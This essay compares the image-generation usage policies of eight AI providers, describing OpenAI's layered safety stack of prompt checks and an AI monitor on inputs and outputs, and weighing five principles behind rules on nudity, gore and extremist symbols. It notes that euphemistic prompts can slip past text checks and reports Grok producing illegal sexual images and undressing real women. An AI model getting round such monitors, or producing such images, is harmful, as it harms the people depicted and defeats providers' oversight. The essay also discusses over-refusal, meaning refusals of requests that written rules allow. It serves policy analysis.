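# The principles behind AI image-generation usage policies

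## What an image policy is, and which principles could explain it

An AI image generator produces a picture from a written description or alters a picture that the user uploads. The companies that offer these programs decide what people may make with them, including whether nudity is acceptable, how much blood a picture can show, which politicians it can depict, and whose cartoon characters it can include. These decisions make up a company's image policy. Part of the policy is a published document that users accept when they sign up. The rest is in guidelines for the software's behaviour, automatic filters, and rules for the public pages where finished pictures appear. These parts do not always match.

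Eight providers matter here. OpenAI offers image generation inside its chatbot ChatGPT and released the current version, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026. Google has the Nano Banana series, whose second version came out earlier in the year, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. Microsoft puts image generation into its Copilot assistant, Meta into Meta AI and its social networks, and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) into the chatbot Grok. Adobe sells its generator, Firefly, alongside its design software. Midjourney is best known for its generator of the same name. Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the company's filters.

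In September 2026, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported 4 billion a week by November, or about 6,600 a second. No staff of human reviewers could look at that many pictures, so software makes nearly all the decisions. A mistake in one case per million would still affect 4,000 pictures a week.

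### The layers of a policy

A usage policy is the set of published rules that bind users of a product, whatever the software blocks. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected these policies from 30 AI developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Developers write the rules into their terms of service or a model's licence, and users who break them may lose some queries or their whole account. The count dates from April 2024, and OpenAI alone has revised its policy three times since.

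Klyman distinguishes a usage policy, which governs people, from a model behaviour policy, which governs how the software responds to requests. OpenAI's model behaviour policy is the Model Spec, a long public document. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its hard rules, which no user or developer can override, and its defaults, which they can. OpenAI writes the Spec to describe the behaviour it is aiming for up to three months ahead, and concedes that its released models do not fully match it. What ChatGPT will draw can therefore be expected to differ somewhat from what the Spec permits.

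The safety stack is the layer below these documents. It is a chain of automatic checks on the request, any uploaded pictures and the finished image, and it is the only layer most users ever encounter.

Rules for public feeds determine who can see pictures that already exist. Under *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI removed realistic sexual acts, realistic graphic violence, dangerous stunts and the stigmatising of body types from the feed of Sora, the video app it closed in April 2026, to keep the feed "appropriate and enjoyable to broad audiences". According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), this filtering was separate from the checks made during creation, with automated systems scanning everything in the feed a second time and hiding more of it from teenagers. Under its *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* rules, Meta removes nudity from its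 feeds whether a camera or an AI model produced it, with exceptions for such things as protest, breastfeeding and photographs of real paintings.

### How the safety stack works

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a technical safety report on the September 2026 version, sets out the order of the company's checks. Suppose someone uploads a colleague's holiday photo and asks ChatGPT to put her in a bikini.

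1. A language model reads the request before the image generator receives it and judges whether it breaks policy. OpenAI calls a rejection at this point an upstream refusal.
2. If the request passes, a monitor examines everything that is about to go into the generator, text and pictures alike. The monitor is another AI model, which OpenAI trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt and about its content rules. It can stop the job here, which OpenAI calls input blocking.
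3. The generator makes the picture.
4. The monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it. If the picture breaks policy, the user gets nothing. This is output blocking.

The bikini request shows why the monitor has to look at words and pictures together. The photo and the description of swimwear are each ordinary, but together they amount to undressing a real woman. OpenAI lists joint analysis of the prompt and upload, aimed at malicious edits, among its protections. Checking the finished picture is also useful, because a prompt full of euphemisms can pass a text check and still produce something explicit.

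The layers overlap, and OpenAI has tried to measure by how much. For Images 2.0, the April 2026 version, OpenAI used an automated grader to identify pictures that broke policy, based on the consensus of ten judgements. It then calculated what share of them the image check caught, what share the prompt check caught, and what share only the prompt check caught. The combined detection rate is the first share plus the third. To take invented numbers, if the image check catches 90 of 100 violating pictures and the prompt check catches 60, including 56 of the same ones, the prompt check adds 4 and the combined rate is 94%.

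Other safeguards come before and after this chain. OpenAI filters the generator's training data to reduce explicit material. It also labels finished pictures as AI-made, with metadata in an industry format called C2PA and with SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. When OpenAI tested the system on prompts written to defeat it, about 1 in 100 still produced a picture that broke policy.

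Nearly all of this is absent with an open-weight model. Someone who runs Stable Diffusion on a home computer is still formally bound by Stability AI's usage policy, but the company doesn't monitor their prompts or the images they generate.

### Why the layer matters

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, for example, contain no general ban on sexual content about adults. They forbid sexual violence, intimate content made without consent, anything that sexualises a minor, and exposing minors to sexual material. A painting of an invented nude adult breaks none of those rules. The Model Spec of February 2025 was also permissive. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, it prohibited outright only sexual content involving minors, and it treated erotica and gore as sensitive content that was acceptable in the right context.

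Yet the system card for Images 2.5 has a category headed "Sexual", which it does not define, and OpenAI tests how reliably its filters stop requests in that category. Any limit on adult nudity in ChatGPT's pictures must therefore come from a layer below the usage policy, and someone who had read only the usage policy could easily predict the wrong outcome. Refusals also become hard to interpret. If ChatGPT declined to paint the nude, it might be over-refusing, which means blocking a request that the provider's own written rules allow, or it might be correctly applying a rule that OpenAI has not published.

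Religious satire is another example besides nudity. The same card includes it in a residual category of things the filters should catch, but the usage policy has no rule against it.

Rules can also change in a lower layer while the top layer stays the same. In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, described a move to more permissive rules, including room for swastikas in educational settings. Yet the usage policy's changelog has no entry between 29 January and 29 October of that year. The usage policy can also be revised without any change specific to image generation, as in the latest revision. The changes in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) concern the training of rival models, protections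 for minors, high-stakes uses, national security and companies that resell access.

### Five candidate principles

This kind of question came up with 3D printers before image generators. Klyman points out that some public libraries with 3D printers forbid patrons to print untraceable guns, sex toys and swastikas. It is hard to find one reason for all three bans. A printed gun can kill someone, a sex toy injures nobody but is awkward in a building full of children, and a swastika upsets the people who see it. Image policies look similarly mixed, and five principles seem worth testing as explanations for them.

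**Harm to the depicted person.** Under this principle, a provider refuses to generate or edit an image of a real, identifiable person if that person has not consented and the image would damage their privacy, safety or reputation. The principle does not cover invented people, or people who are not in the picture, such as a painter whose style the software copies or a voter who believes a forged photo. A broader harm principle would include the painter and the voter.

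**Real-world uplift.** This is how much the tool adds to what someone bent on harm could already do without it. For a single attempt it can be written as a difference between two chances:

uplift = P(harm with the tool) − P(harm with the best alternative)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a forger succeeds 60 per cent of the time with the generator and 50 per cent of the time with ordinary editing software. The formula gives an uplift of 10 percentage points for one determined person, but a free tool also changes how many people try. If 10 people would have learned photo editing for the purpose and 1,000 will type a sentence into the generator, the expected number of successful forgeries rises from 5 to 600, even though the uplift per attempt is the same. A policy therefore has to consider speed, cost and scale as well as realism.

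OpenAI sometimes reasons roughly this way. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the report on the March 2025 generator, discusses "marginal risks" and gives the example of altering photographs in ways that harm the people in them. For Images 2.5, OpenAI went further and tested whether the model could answer questions on biology and hacking by writing the answers inside a picture. The model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk in both fields, but OpenAI applied its strict biological safeguards as a precaution, so even here the rule is stricter than the measured uplift would require.

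One problem with the principle is that a provider's reason to refuse gets weaker whenever a rival loosens its rules. The best alternative includes other companies' generators and every open-weight model, so a rival's looser rules reduce the provider's own uplift. A whole industry could abandon a rule this way, with each company correctly arguing that users could turn to the others.

**Offence** is shock, disgust or insult felt by viewers, as distinct from harm to anyone's interests. The distinction goes back to John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. Joel Feinberg drew the boundary more exactly in *Harm to Others* (1984) and *Offense to Others* (1985). He defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, which can happen without the victim's knowledge, as when strangers pass round a fake nude of a woman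 who never hears of it. Offence is an unpleasant state of mind, so someone has to feel it. Feinberg accepted that the law may sometimes forbid serious offence, but only after weighing the value of the conduct against how intense the offence is, how easily people could have avoided it and whether they chose to risk it.

Avoidability matters a good deal for image generators. The person who asks for a gory picture is at first its only viewer, and can hardly complain of having to see it. Offence is therefore a decent reason for a feed rule and a rather weak one for refusing to draw something in a private chat. (Mill and Feinberg were writing about what the state may forbid. A company that declines to draw a picture puts nobody in prison, so their distinction is useful here for sorting rules and does not settle whether a company is entitled to have them.)

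**Legal exposure** is the risk that someone sues, fines or prosecutes the provider over what its tool makes. If this risk explains a policy's limits, they should follow statutes and court cases, differ between countries, and be strictest where those who could take the provider to court have money and lawyers. Whether an image hurts anyone should matter only as far as it affects the provider's legal risk.

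**Fit with audience and brand.** A provider may refuse an image simply because its customers would not expect to find it in the product. Adobe provides the clearest example in the rules for its services in general, not just its image generator. It accepts explicit sexual content only in private storage, and nudity only behind a "mature content" wall. Its violence rules also depend on the service's target audience and how visible the content is. Oddly, Adobe says its violence policy aims to limit offline harm. Visibility might affect offline harm, since more people see a public image, but it affects much more directly who will be put off the product.

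It can be difficult to tell from outside whether a company adopted a rule to limit its legal exposure or to protect its brand. OpenAI's three goals in the Model Spec are to help users, prevent serious harm and keep its "license to operate". That last phrase is broad enough to cover pressure from regulators, public anger or the worries of business customers.

### Eight test requests

The principles agree on the easy cases. All five condemn a fake photograph of a real woman being raped, so a ban on such images is not evidence for one principle over the others. The table therefore lists requests on which they disagree. To get definite predictions, we assume that nobody in the pictures has consented and that the provider is an American company with a broad, mainstream audience and no licence from Disney. The offence column applies the offence principle without Feinberg's allowance for things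 people choose to look at.

| Request | Harm to the depicted person | Real-world uplift | Offence | Legal exposure | Audience and brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An oil painting of an invented nude adult | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| A photo of a named woman, edited to put her in a bikini | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Unclear: a bikini may not count as "intimate" in law | Refuse |
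| Severed limbs in a horror scene | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| A swastika flag in 1930s Berlin | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| A photorealistic arrest of a head of state | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Unclear: possible defamation | Refuse |
| A mocking cartoon of the same leader | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Unclear: depends who would complain |
| Darth Vader at a birthday party | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
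| A street scene in a named living artist's style | Allow | Allow, unless lost commissions count as harm | Allow | Unclear: copyright does not protect a style as such | Allow, except in a tool sold to artists |

Some rows distinguish between the principles better than others. Darth Vader is the clearest case because only legal exposure predicts a refusal. He is not a real person's likeness in the relevant sense, children like him, and a plastic mask would serve the same purpose as the picture. The bikini edit separates harm from offence, since the picture would shock almost no one on a beach holiday website but may still humiliate the woman in it. The two pictures of the head of state also separate them, because a fake photograph of an arrest can make people believe it happened, while a cartoon deceives nobody but may insult the leader's supporters much more.

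The table is weaker at separating harm from uplift, because the two lead to the same answer in nearly every row, but they diverge over time. Once everyone has an open-weight model that can produce the bikini edit in seconds, one more company's refusal prevents very little, so the uplift argument for refusing weakens. The harm argument still holds, because the woman has the same interest as before in not having the picture made.

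The brand column deserves the most suspicion because it predicts a refusal almost wherever anyone might be embarrassed, which makes it hard to disprove from a single company's rules. Comparing companies is a better test. If audience and brand explain the line on severed limbs, a tool for office workers and a tool for film artists should treat the same request differently. If harm to the depicted person explains the line on the bikini edit, both tools should treat that request the same way.

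### What would count as an explanation

A principle explains where a provider draws a line if it predicts both what the provider allows and what it refuses, and if the line stays the same when outside pressure changes.

The first half of that standard is needed because refusals alone are too easy to explain. With five principles to choose from, a company could find one to fit any refusal and defend each of its rules with a different one. The images it permits are a better test of the principle it claims. If a provider blocks the swastika flag because it offends people but draws severed limbs, its rule is not about offence in general. Providers often cannot check the fact their principle depends on, so they draw the line at something they can check. This is the only legitimate reason for a mismatch between a principle and a rule. Meta, for example, removes sexual images from its feeds by default,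 and the reason it gives is that some of them will be non-consensual or show minors. The rule removes many harmless pictures, but preventing harm may still explain it. That reasoning covers a photograph of a stranger whose consent Meta cannot verify, but not an oil painting of a woman who does not exist.

The other half, about pressure, depends on the principle. If a policy rests on legal exposure or brand, its limits should change when the company faces a lawsuit or a public scandal. If it rests on harm to the depicted person, they should not, because a fake nude is just as bad for its subject when the company is under no pressure. If it rests on uplift, the limits can change, but only when the technology does. So if a company first shows concern for the people in its pictures just as a regulator does, that concern probably doesn't explain its earlier policy.

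Companies can also learn from public pressure, so applying the test takes more judgment than it seems to. An outcry may be how a company finds out that thousands of people are using its tool in a way it had not foreseen, and a company that cared only about harm would then be right to change its rule. The important question in such a case is what the company already knew, from its own testing or from complaints, before the headlines appeared.

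## The written rules on sexual content

All eight providers forbid sexual images of children and, in varying terms, sexual images of real adults who have not consented to them. Their rules on invented adults differ. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* ban all nudity, including images of people in showers or on toilets. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, has no rule against nude or pornographic images of invented adults.

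The other texts fall between these two, and they differ in what they cover. Adobe's *Generative AI User Guidelines* (2026) cover Firefly and the company's other generative features. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) binds users, whereas its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* describe what the company wants its chatbot to produce. Microsoft has a content policy for Image Creator, Bing's image generator. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) still applies when customers run the company's models on their own computers. Meta's published rule covers only what people share on its networks, so Meta AI could in principle generate images that Meta would remove if someone shared them there.

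| Provider | Invented adults | Real adults without consent | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | No "nudity", "sexualized imagery" or "people in showers" | "especially strict action" over "sexualized images of real people" | Nothing that "in any way sexualizes children or minors" |
| Microsoft | No "adult content" | No "sexual exploitation"; no "degrading or demeaning images" of individuals | No "sexual exploitation" |
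| Adobe | No "pornographic material or explicit nudity" | Only through "privacy, publicity, or other rights" | No "nude minors or minors in a sexual manner" |
| Google | No "sexually explicit content", with possible exceptions for art, education, science and documentary | No "non-consensual intimate imagery" | Nothing relating to "child sexual abuse or exploitation" |
| Stability AI | No "sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence"; plain nudity not mentioned | No "non-consensual intimate imagery" | No abuse material or "suggestive depictions of minors" |
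| Meta (shared images) | No visible genitals or female nipples in digital imagery, with medical, protest and similar exceptions | Removes sexual imagery by default, partly because some is "non-consensual" | A separate standard on child exploitation and nudity |
| OpenAI | No general ban; "sexual violence" only | No "non-consensual intimate content" | No "sexualizing children" |
| SpaceXSI | No rule | No "undressing or nudifying real persons" | No "sexualizing or exploiting children" |

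### Children and real adults

The clauses on children are the most uniform, and they reach further than harm to the depicted person, which covers only real children. OpenAI, however, bans child sexual abuse material "whether or not any portion is AI generated", and Midjourney covers "real images as well as generated images". No provider writes in an exception for a child who has never existed. (Google's clause on exceptions technically applies to its whole policy, child abuse included, but it is hard to imagine the company using it there.)

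A wider harm argument covers sexual images of children even when nobody posed for them. Convincing fakes take up the time of investigators looking for real victims, and an abuser can use a picture to persuade a child that abuse is normal. Many countries also criminalise these images, and a company could ban them to avoid causing offence or to protect its brand. Because all of these principles support a ban, the clauses on children cannot show which one the companies were following.

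The clauses on real adults are more informative because their wording differs between companies. OpenAI, Google and Stability AI make consent the test, as we would expect if the aim were to prevent harm to the person depicted. A woman who asks for a nude portrait of herself wrongs nobody, and OpenAI's usage policy has no rule against it. Midjourney's policy prohibits the portrait because it bans nudity regardless of who asks. OpenAI also referred to harm in a letter to two US senators, which described the "devastating impacts" of intimate images on individuals. The previous version of OpenAI's policy, from October 2025, had the same clause, so the rule was not a response to the later outcry over Grok's undressing of real women.

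Adobe's wording looks more like protection against lawsuits. Its generative guidelines have no clause on intimate images of real people, only a ban on violating other people's legal rights. Its rules for hosted files are more direct. They list "deepfake nudity" among the things Adobe never permits and define the whole category by the harm it causes. SpaceXSI puts its ban on undressing people under the heading "Comply with the law", while a separate heading on harming people and property covers things such as chemical weapons. This placement suggests that the ban is more about legal compliance than harm, but it is probably weak evidence, because the legal heading also has a subsection on "causing harm" that includes animal cruelty.

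Editing a photo of a colleague to put her in a bikini is a harder case for these policies than a fake nude. SpaceXSI's wording covers the edit most directly, since swapping a dress for a bikini is a way of undressing someone. Google's help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists "using someone's image without their consent" as a privacy violation, which applies whatever she is wearing. OpenAI does not define "intimate", but it also forbids using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A photorealistic bikini edit breaks that rule, but an obvious cartoon of her in a bikini might not, although she could find it just as humiliating.

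Midjourney bars pictures of real people that someone could use to harass or harm them, and Microsoft bars demeaning ones, so both companies' rules cover the bikini edit if a reviewer judges it to be more than an ordinary beach picture. Whether Stability AI's policy covers it depends on what counts as intimate, which the policy doesn't define. Adobe's rule depends on privacy and publicity law, and therefore on where the people involved live. Meta's nudity rule doesn't apply, because a bikini covers all the body parts it lists. Another rule, such as one on harassment, would have to cover the edit.

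The bikini edit therefore breaks a rule about a person's control over her own image, but not one about exposed skin. This is some evidence that SpaceXSI, Google and OpenAI wrote their rules with harm to the depicted person in mind, whatever prompted each company to write them.

In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned Meta's decision to leave up an Instagram video, reportedly made with AI, that impersonated a woman. The Board also asked for stronger protection for targets who are not public figures. Meta seems to have given famous people more attention. Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* describes internal guidance under which Meta's AI could respond to a request for sexualised pictures of Taylor Swift with a picture of her holding a large fish.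 The comparison is loose because the guidance and the Instagram decision concern different parts of the company, but preventing harm to the person depicted is no reason to protect a singer better than a private citizen.

### Adults who do not exist

SpaceXSI's usage policy, like OpenAI's, has no rule against an oil painting of an invented nude adult. It forbids "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" as an example of violating someone's privacy or publicity rights, which an invented person doesn't have. Stability AI forbids sexual acts, so its rule doesn't cover a nude woman lying on a couch. Google forbids content made for "pornography or sexual gratification" but considers artistic purpose, so the painting should be allowed, though the company says only that it "may" make exceptions.

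Whether Adobe allows the painting depends on the word "explicit", which its generative guidelines do not define. Adobe presumably allows a figure seen from behind but may not allow a full frontal nude. Microsoft's term, "adult content", is even vaguer and probably covers the painting. Midjourney clearly prohibits it.

Meta's policy is the oddest because it allows a photograph of a nude oil painting, with a warning label and for adults only, but removes a generated picture in the same style. It applies its rule to digital nudity "regardless of whether it looks 'photorealistic'". Consent cannot explain the difference, because a painter might have used an unwilling model and the software used no model. Perhaps Meta treats a physical canvas as a sign of artistic purpose that a moderator can check.

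Midjourney, Microsoft, Adobe, Google and Stability AI all forbid pornography, and Meta removes it from its feeds, even when every person in it is invented. Pornography of invented people can't harm anyone it depicts, so a ban on it needs another justification.

### Can harm justify a general ban?

The best harm-based justification for refusing all nudes is that filters make mistakes. A filter has only the prompt and the image to work from, so it can't check consent, and a face that looks invented may belong to a real person. Age is harder still to judge, because an invented person has no actual age and "adult" can only mean "looks adult". A company that refuses all nudes avoids making either judgement.

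Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off in banning all generated nudity. Suppose users ask for a million nudes in a week, and 1 per cent of the requests, or 10,000, are attempts to depict a child, or a real person without consent. A filter that targets only those requests misses 5 per cent of them, so 500 harmful pictures get through. Nudity in general is easier to detect, so a filter enforcing a total ban misses only 1 per cent, and 100 get through. The ban therefore stops 400 more harmful pictures than the narrower filter, but it also blocks about 980,000 harmless ones, or 2,450 for each additional harmful picture it stops (ignoring the harmless pictures that the narrower filter would block by mistake). Someone could reasonably accept that trade-off, because a fake nude can wreck a person's life, while a user who can't generate a nude loses rather little. But the case for the ban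 depends on how many more harmful pictures it stops than the narrower filter does, so it weakens as that filter improves.

The narrow filter is improving. In November 2026 OpenAI released a detector for child sexual abuse images, built with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of such material. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), partner companies found in early tests that it flagged 48 per cent fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. Each flag is therefore about twice as likely to be right, since the same number of correct flags falls among 52 images instead of 100. This large gain is relative, so the share of correct flags could have risen from 10 to 20 per cent or from 45 to 90. The detector also produces a score to guide human reviewers, but a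 service that generates thousands of images a second cannot wait for human review.

Grok's record also gives the argument some support. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reported that Grok had produced illegal sexual images of children, and that users could still make sexualised images of real people without their consent after the company issued a fix. The company had a permissive rule for invented adults and also failed to protect real people. But this is only one company, and its safeguards may have been poor for other reasons.

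Even if filters are as unreliable as claimed, that justifies a narrower ban than most of these companies have. The danger of a mistake is greatest with photorealism, uploaded photographs, named people and youthful figures. It is close to zero for an oil painting of a grey-haired man when the user has supplied neither a name nor a photo. A company worried only about mistakes would refuse the risky requests and allow ones like the oil painting. Google partly does this by making an allowance for art. Midjourney does the opposite by banning pictures of people in showers, even when they show nothing explicit.

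Another harm-based justification is that children use these products. OpenAI forbids exposing minors to sexual content but has had trouble identifying them. Axios put the error rate of ChatGPT's age prediction above 10 per cent, which is a serious problem for a service with millions of teenage users. That problem justifies better age checks, but not refusing an adult who has proved her age. Stability AI bans images of sexual acts even though it requires all its users to be adults.

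### Offence, brand and the shops

Google's stated aim for Gemini is to avoid "real-world harm or offence", and Meta explains its nudity rule partly by users who "may be sensitive" because of culture or age. Such reasons can also justify a cautious default in a private chat. Midjourney warns that prompts will occasionally produce unsafe pictures by accident, and someone who asks for a Roman bathhouse may not want nudity. An opt-in setting for nudity would solve that problem without a ban.

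Midjourney has no such setting. Its rules apply even to deleted images, direct messages with its software and Stealth Mode, which keeps a user's pictures out of public view, although nobody would come across these images by accident. Midjourney's stated reason is to keep the platform welcoming to "the broadest number of users", which concerns its brand more than any particular viewer. Convenience may also matter, since Midjourney describes itself as a small team, and a single rule for public and private pictures is easier to enforce than two.

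Adobe is a good test of whether offence to viewers or concern for reputation better explains these rules, because it both stores pictures and makes them. A customer may keep explicit material in private storage but may not generate pornography with Firefly. Offence to viewers doesn't easily explain this difference, since the customer is the audience in both cases. Concern for Adobe's reputation does, because its own software would have made the generated picture. Legal caution might too, since a company that makes a picture could be easier to sue than one that only stores it. Concern for reputation explains less well why Adobe, which sells to artists, for whom the nude is a standard subject, has a fine-art exception for hosted files but not in its generative guidelines.

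Some companies have to restrict sexual content, whatever their own views, because they sell through another company's store. Apple has long kept overtly sexual material out of its App Store. Adobe's *Content Requirements* for plug-ins, the add-ons that outside developers write for its programs, exclude any that "generate adult content", including nudity. It is harder to show that stores or card companies dictated the policies of the eight providers, because none of them gives such a rule as its reason. ChatGPT and Grok both have iPhone apps, yet neither company's usage policy has a general ban on adult nudity. A provider can satisfy Apple by blocking sexual images inside the app, without adding a ban to the policy that covers its website.

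Stability AI's ban on sexually explicit content shows that a written rule may do little to reduce the supply of pictures. The ban was new in July 2025, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). Civitai, a site for sharing image models and the pictures made with them, withdrew Stability AI's main models from its own generator and announced the removal of fewer than 6,000 images. People who had already downloaded the models still had them, so preventing real-world uplift gives Stability AI little reason for the rule. The company could still influence businesses that need its licence, and so how publicly its name appeared next to pornography. The list of banned material also includes "illegal pornographic content", which is nearly redundant given the ban on all sexual acts, so the broader rule may have been added later.

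OpenAI came closest to loosening its rules. Joanne Jang told NPR in 2024 that "enabling deepfakes is out of the question, period", but that the company wanted to discuss whether nude images should always be off limits (quoted in Reason, 2024). That position matches almost exactly the principle of preventing harm to the person depicted. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended a plan to offer erotica to adults, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025). OpenAI had dropped the plan by the end of March 2026. Axios attributed the decision to errors in age prediction, worries among staff, and worries among investors alarmed by the Grok affair. Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios that OpenAI also did not want the "regulatory pressure".

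Investors had become more nervous in those five months, which is a matter of brand and legal exposure, but nothing about invented adults had changed. The age errors are a harm-based reason, but that reason would disappear if OpenAI could reliably verify its users' ages. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article, reported in September that the adult mode still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions applied to everyone. It described the idea as more mature conversations, including erotic ones, so it is uncertain whether the option would have covered pictures.

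## The written rules on violence and extremist symbols

A rule about violence or extremism can ban all depictions of the subject (a depiction rule) or only those that promote or glorify it (an endorsement rule). One of Francisco Goya's prints in *The Disasters of War* shows mutilated corpses strung up on a tree without glorifying the violence. A company with a depiction rule on gore would refuse to generate a similar picture, while one with an endorsement rule would have no reason to refuse.

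Most providers' rules on gore restrict what images can show, while their rules on terrorism and hate prohibit promoting or assisting either one. Although terrorists do far more damage than horror films, this difference makes sense if the companies ban gore because of how it makes viewers feel, and extremist material because of what it might persuade people to do.

The table applies each company's wording to two of the test requests. Adobe appears twice because Adobe (2024) set separate guidelines for Experience Cloud, its marketing software for businesses. OpenAI's row covers only its usage policy. The table omits Meta because its detailed rules on violence and hate govern what people post on its networks.

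| Provider | Gore | Terrorism and hate | Allows severed limbs in a horror scene? | Allows a swastika flag in 1930s Berlin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Depiction: "blood", "severed limbs" | Nothing specific on terrorism; no offensive content that "can be viewed as racist" | No | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Depiction: "graphic violence or gore" | Both: nothing that "depicts an act of terrorism" or praises terrorists | No | Probably |
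| Stability AI | Depiction: "extreme gore" | Endorsement: no "support" for terrorist or hate groups | Probably not | Yes |
| Google | Depiction, with allowance for context: "gratuitous violence" | Nothing that "facilitates" extremism or hatred | Unclear | Yes |
| Adobe, Experience Cloud | Depiction: "graphic violence or gore" | Endorsement: no "promotion of terrorism" | No | Yes |
| Adobe, general | Endorsement: do not "glorify" it | Endorsement: do not "promote terrorism" | Yes | Yes |
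| OpenAI | No rule for adults | No using the service for "terrorism or violence" | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceXSI | No rule | Endorsement: no "pro-terrorist activities"; nothing on hate speech | Yes | Yes, where legal |

### Gore

Midjourney has the widest definition of gore, which includes blood, pestilence, detached body parts, and images of shooting or bombing someone. Taken literally, this rules out images of a boxer's nosebleed, most paintings of the Crucifixion, and the disembodied hand from *The Addams Family*. Midjourney also asks users to avoid "visually shocking or disturbing content", a standard based on viewers' reactions that closely fits the offence principle.

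Google wants Gemini to avoid "sensational, shocking or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional". This includes fiction even though nobody can injure a fictional victim. Google also considers artistic and other contexts, so the horror scene depends on whether the gore is gratuitous. A director might argue that severed limbs are the whole point of the scene, while a reviewer might consider them gratuitous for that very reason. Google's usage policy is looser than its guidelines for Gemini, forbidding only content that "facilitates" violence, which a horror picture does not do. A user who asks for the scene therefore doesn't break the usage policy, even if Gemini should refuse under its guidelines.

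Microsoft's content policy for Bing's Image Creator forbids all graphic violence and gore, but it forbids content about self-injury only if it praises, encourages or explains it. A restrained picture of a woman looking at the scars on her arm would be acceptable. Microsoft seems to ban gore to spare viewers the sight of it, and to restrict self-injury content because viewers might copy what they see. Stability AI bans only "extreme gore" and gives mutilation and torture as examples, so its rule probably covers severed limbs but not a boxer's bloody nose.

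Adobe's two documents offer a test of the audience principle. In its general guidelines, Adobe (2026) tells users not to glorify graphic violence or gore, so the horror scene is acceptable unless it glorifies the violence. In Experience Cloud, Adobe bans gore itself. Someone designing a film poster may need to show severed limbs, but a company sending a marketing email doesn't, and wouldn't want its brand associated with them. We would expect this difference if the rules depend on audience and brand. But the Experience Cloud text is also 21 months older, so Adobe may have relaxed its wording without revising the earlier document.

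OpenAI's usage policy treats violence as something people might use the service to commit. It prohibits using the tools for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", which doesn't cover drawing a horror scene. It addresses graphic violence as subject matter only in the clause on exposing minors to it. A lower-level document, OpenAI's report on the March 2025 generator, gave a more detailed rule. OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts but aimed to prevent photorealistic graphic violence "in certain contexts", which the report didn't specify. Both documents therefore allow a painted horror scene, but a photorealistic one might not be allowed.

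Legal risk explains little about these rules. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act*, a help page about the British law, lists the kinds of content that the law treats as harmful to children. It lists content that "depicts realistic graphic violence" separately from content that promotes serious violence against a person. The law thus gives companies a reason to keep realistic gore away from children, even in images meant to condemn violence, but no reason for Midjourney to stop adults from making cartoons with blood in them.

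### Terrorism and hate

Microsoft is the only provider whose text expressly bars showing an act of terrorism. A teacher who wants to illustrate the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 would break the rule, since Microsoft states no exception for history. Protecting the brand explains a rule this broad better than preventing harm does, because the teacher's picture wouldn't recruit anyone to terrorism. A rule that barred only endorsing terrorism would allow a picture of a cartoon mouse flying a plane into the twin towers, which promotes nothing but is cruel to the bereaved, and Microsoft's software would have made it.

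Midjourney's rule on hate also depends on how viewers might see an image. It covers offensive content that "can be viewed as" racist, homophobic or derogatory to a community, so an image can break the rule whatever its maker intended. Stability AI's rule depends instead on the message, forbidding the promotion of hateful content and support for organisations associated with terrorism or hate. Adobe's general guidelines bar hateful or highly offensive content only if it "attacks or dehumanizes" a group.

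SpaceXSI (2026) lists "pro-terrorist activities" under a ban on critically harming human life or promoting such harm. It has no clause on hate speech, so a racist caricature of an invented person breaks its usage policy only if the picture is illegal where the user lives. OpenAI's usage policy has no clause specifically on hateful pictures, though it forbids harassment and threats. The layers below that policy are stricter. OpenAI tests its filters for Images 2.5 on hate and extremism as categories separate from gore, but it defines neither hate nor extremism. Its July 2025 guidance also gave "content glorifying terrorism" as an example of what users may not make, which is clearly a rule against endorsement.

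In its licence for Chameleon, one of its research models, Meta forbids users to promote or generate unlawful content, giving violence and terrorism as examples. Horror pictures are lawful in most places, so the clause would not affect them there. The licence does not apply to the Meta AI app.

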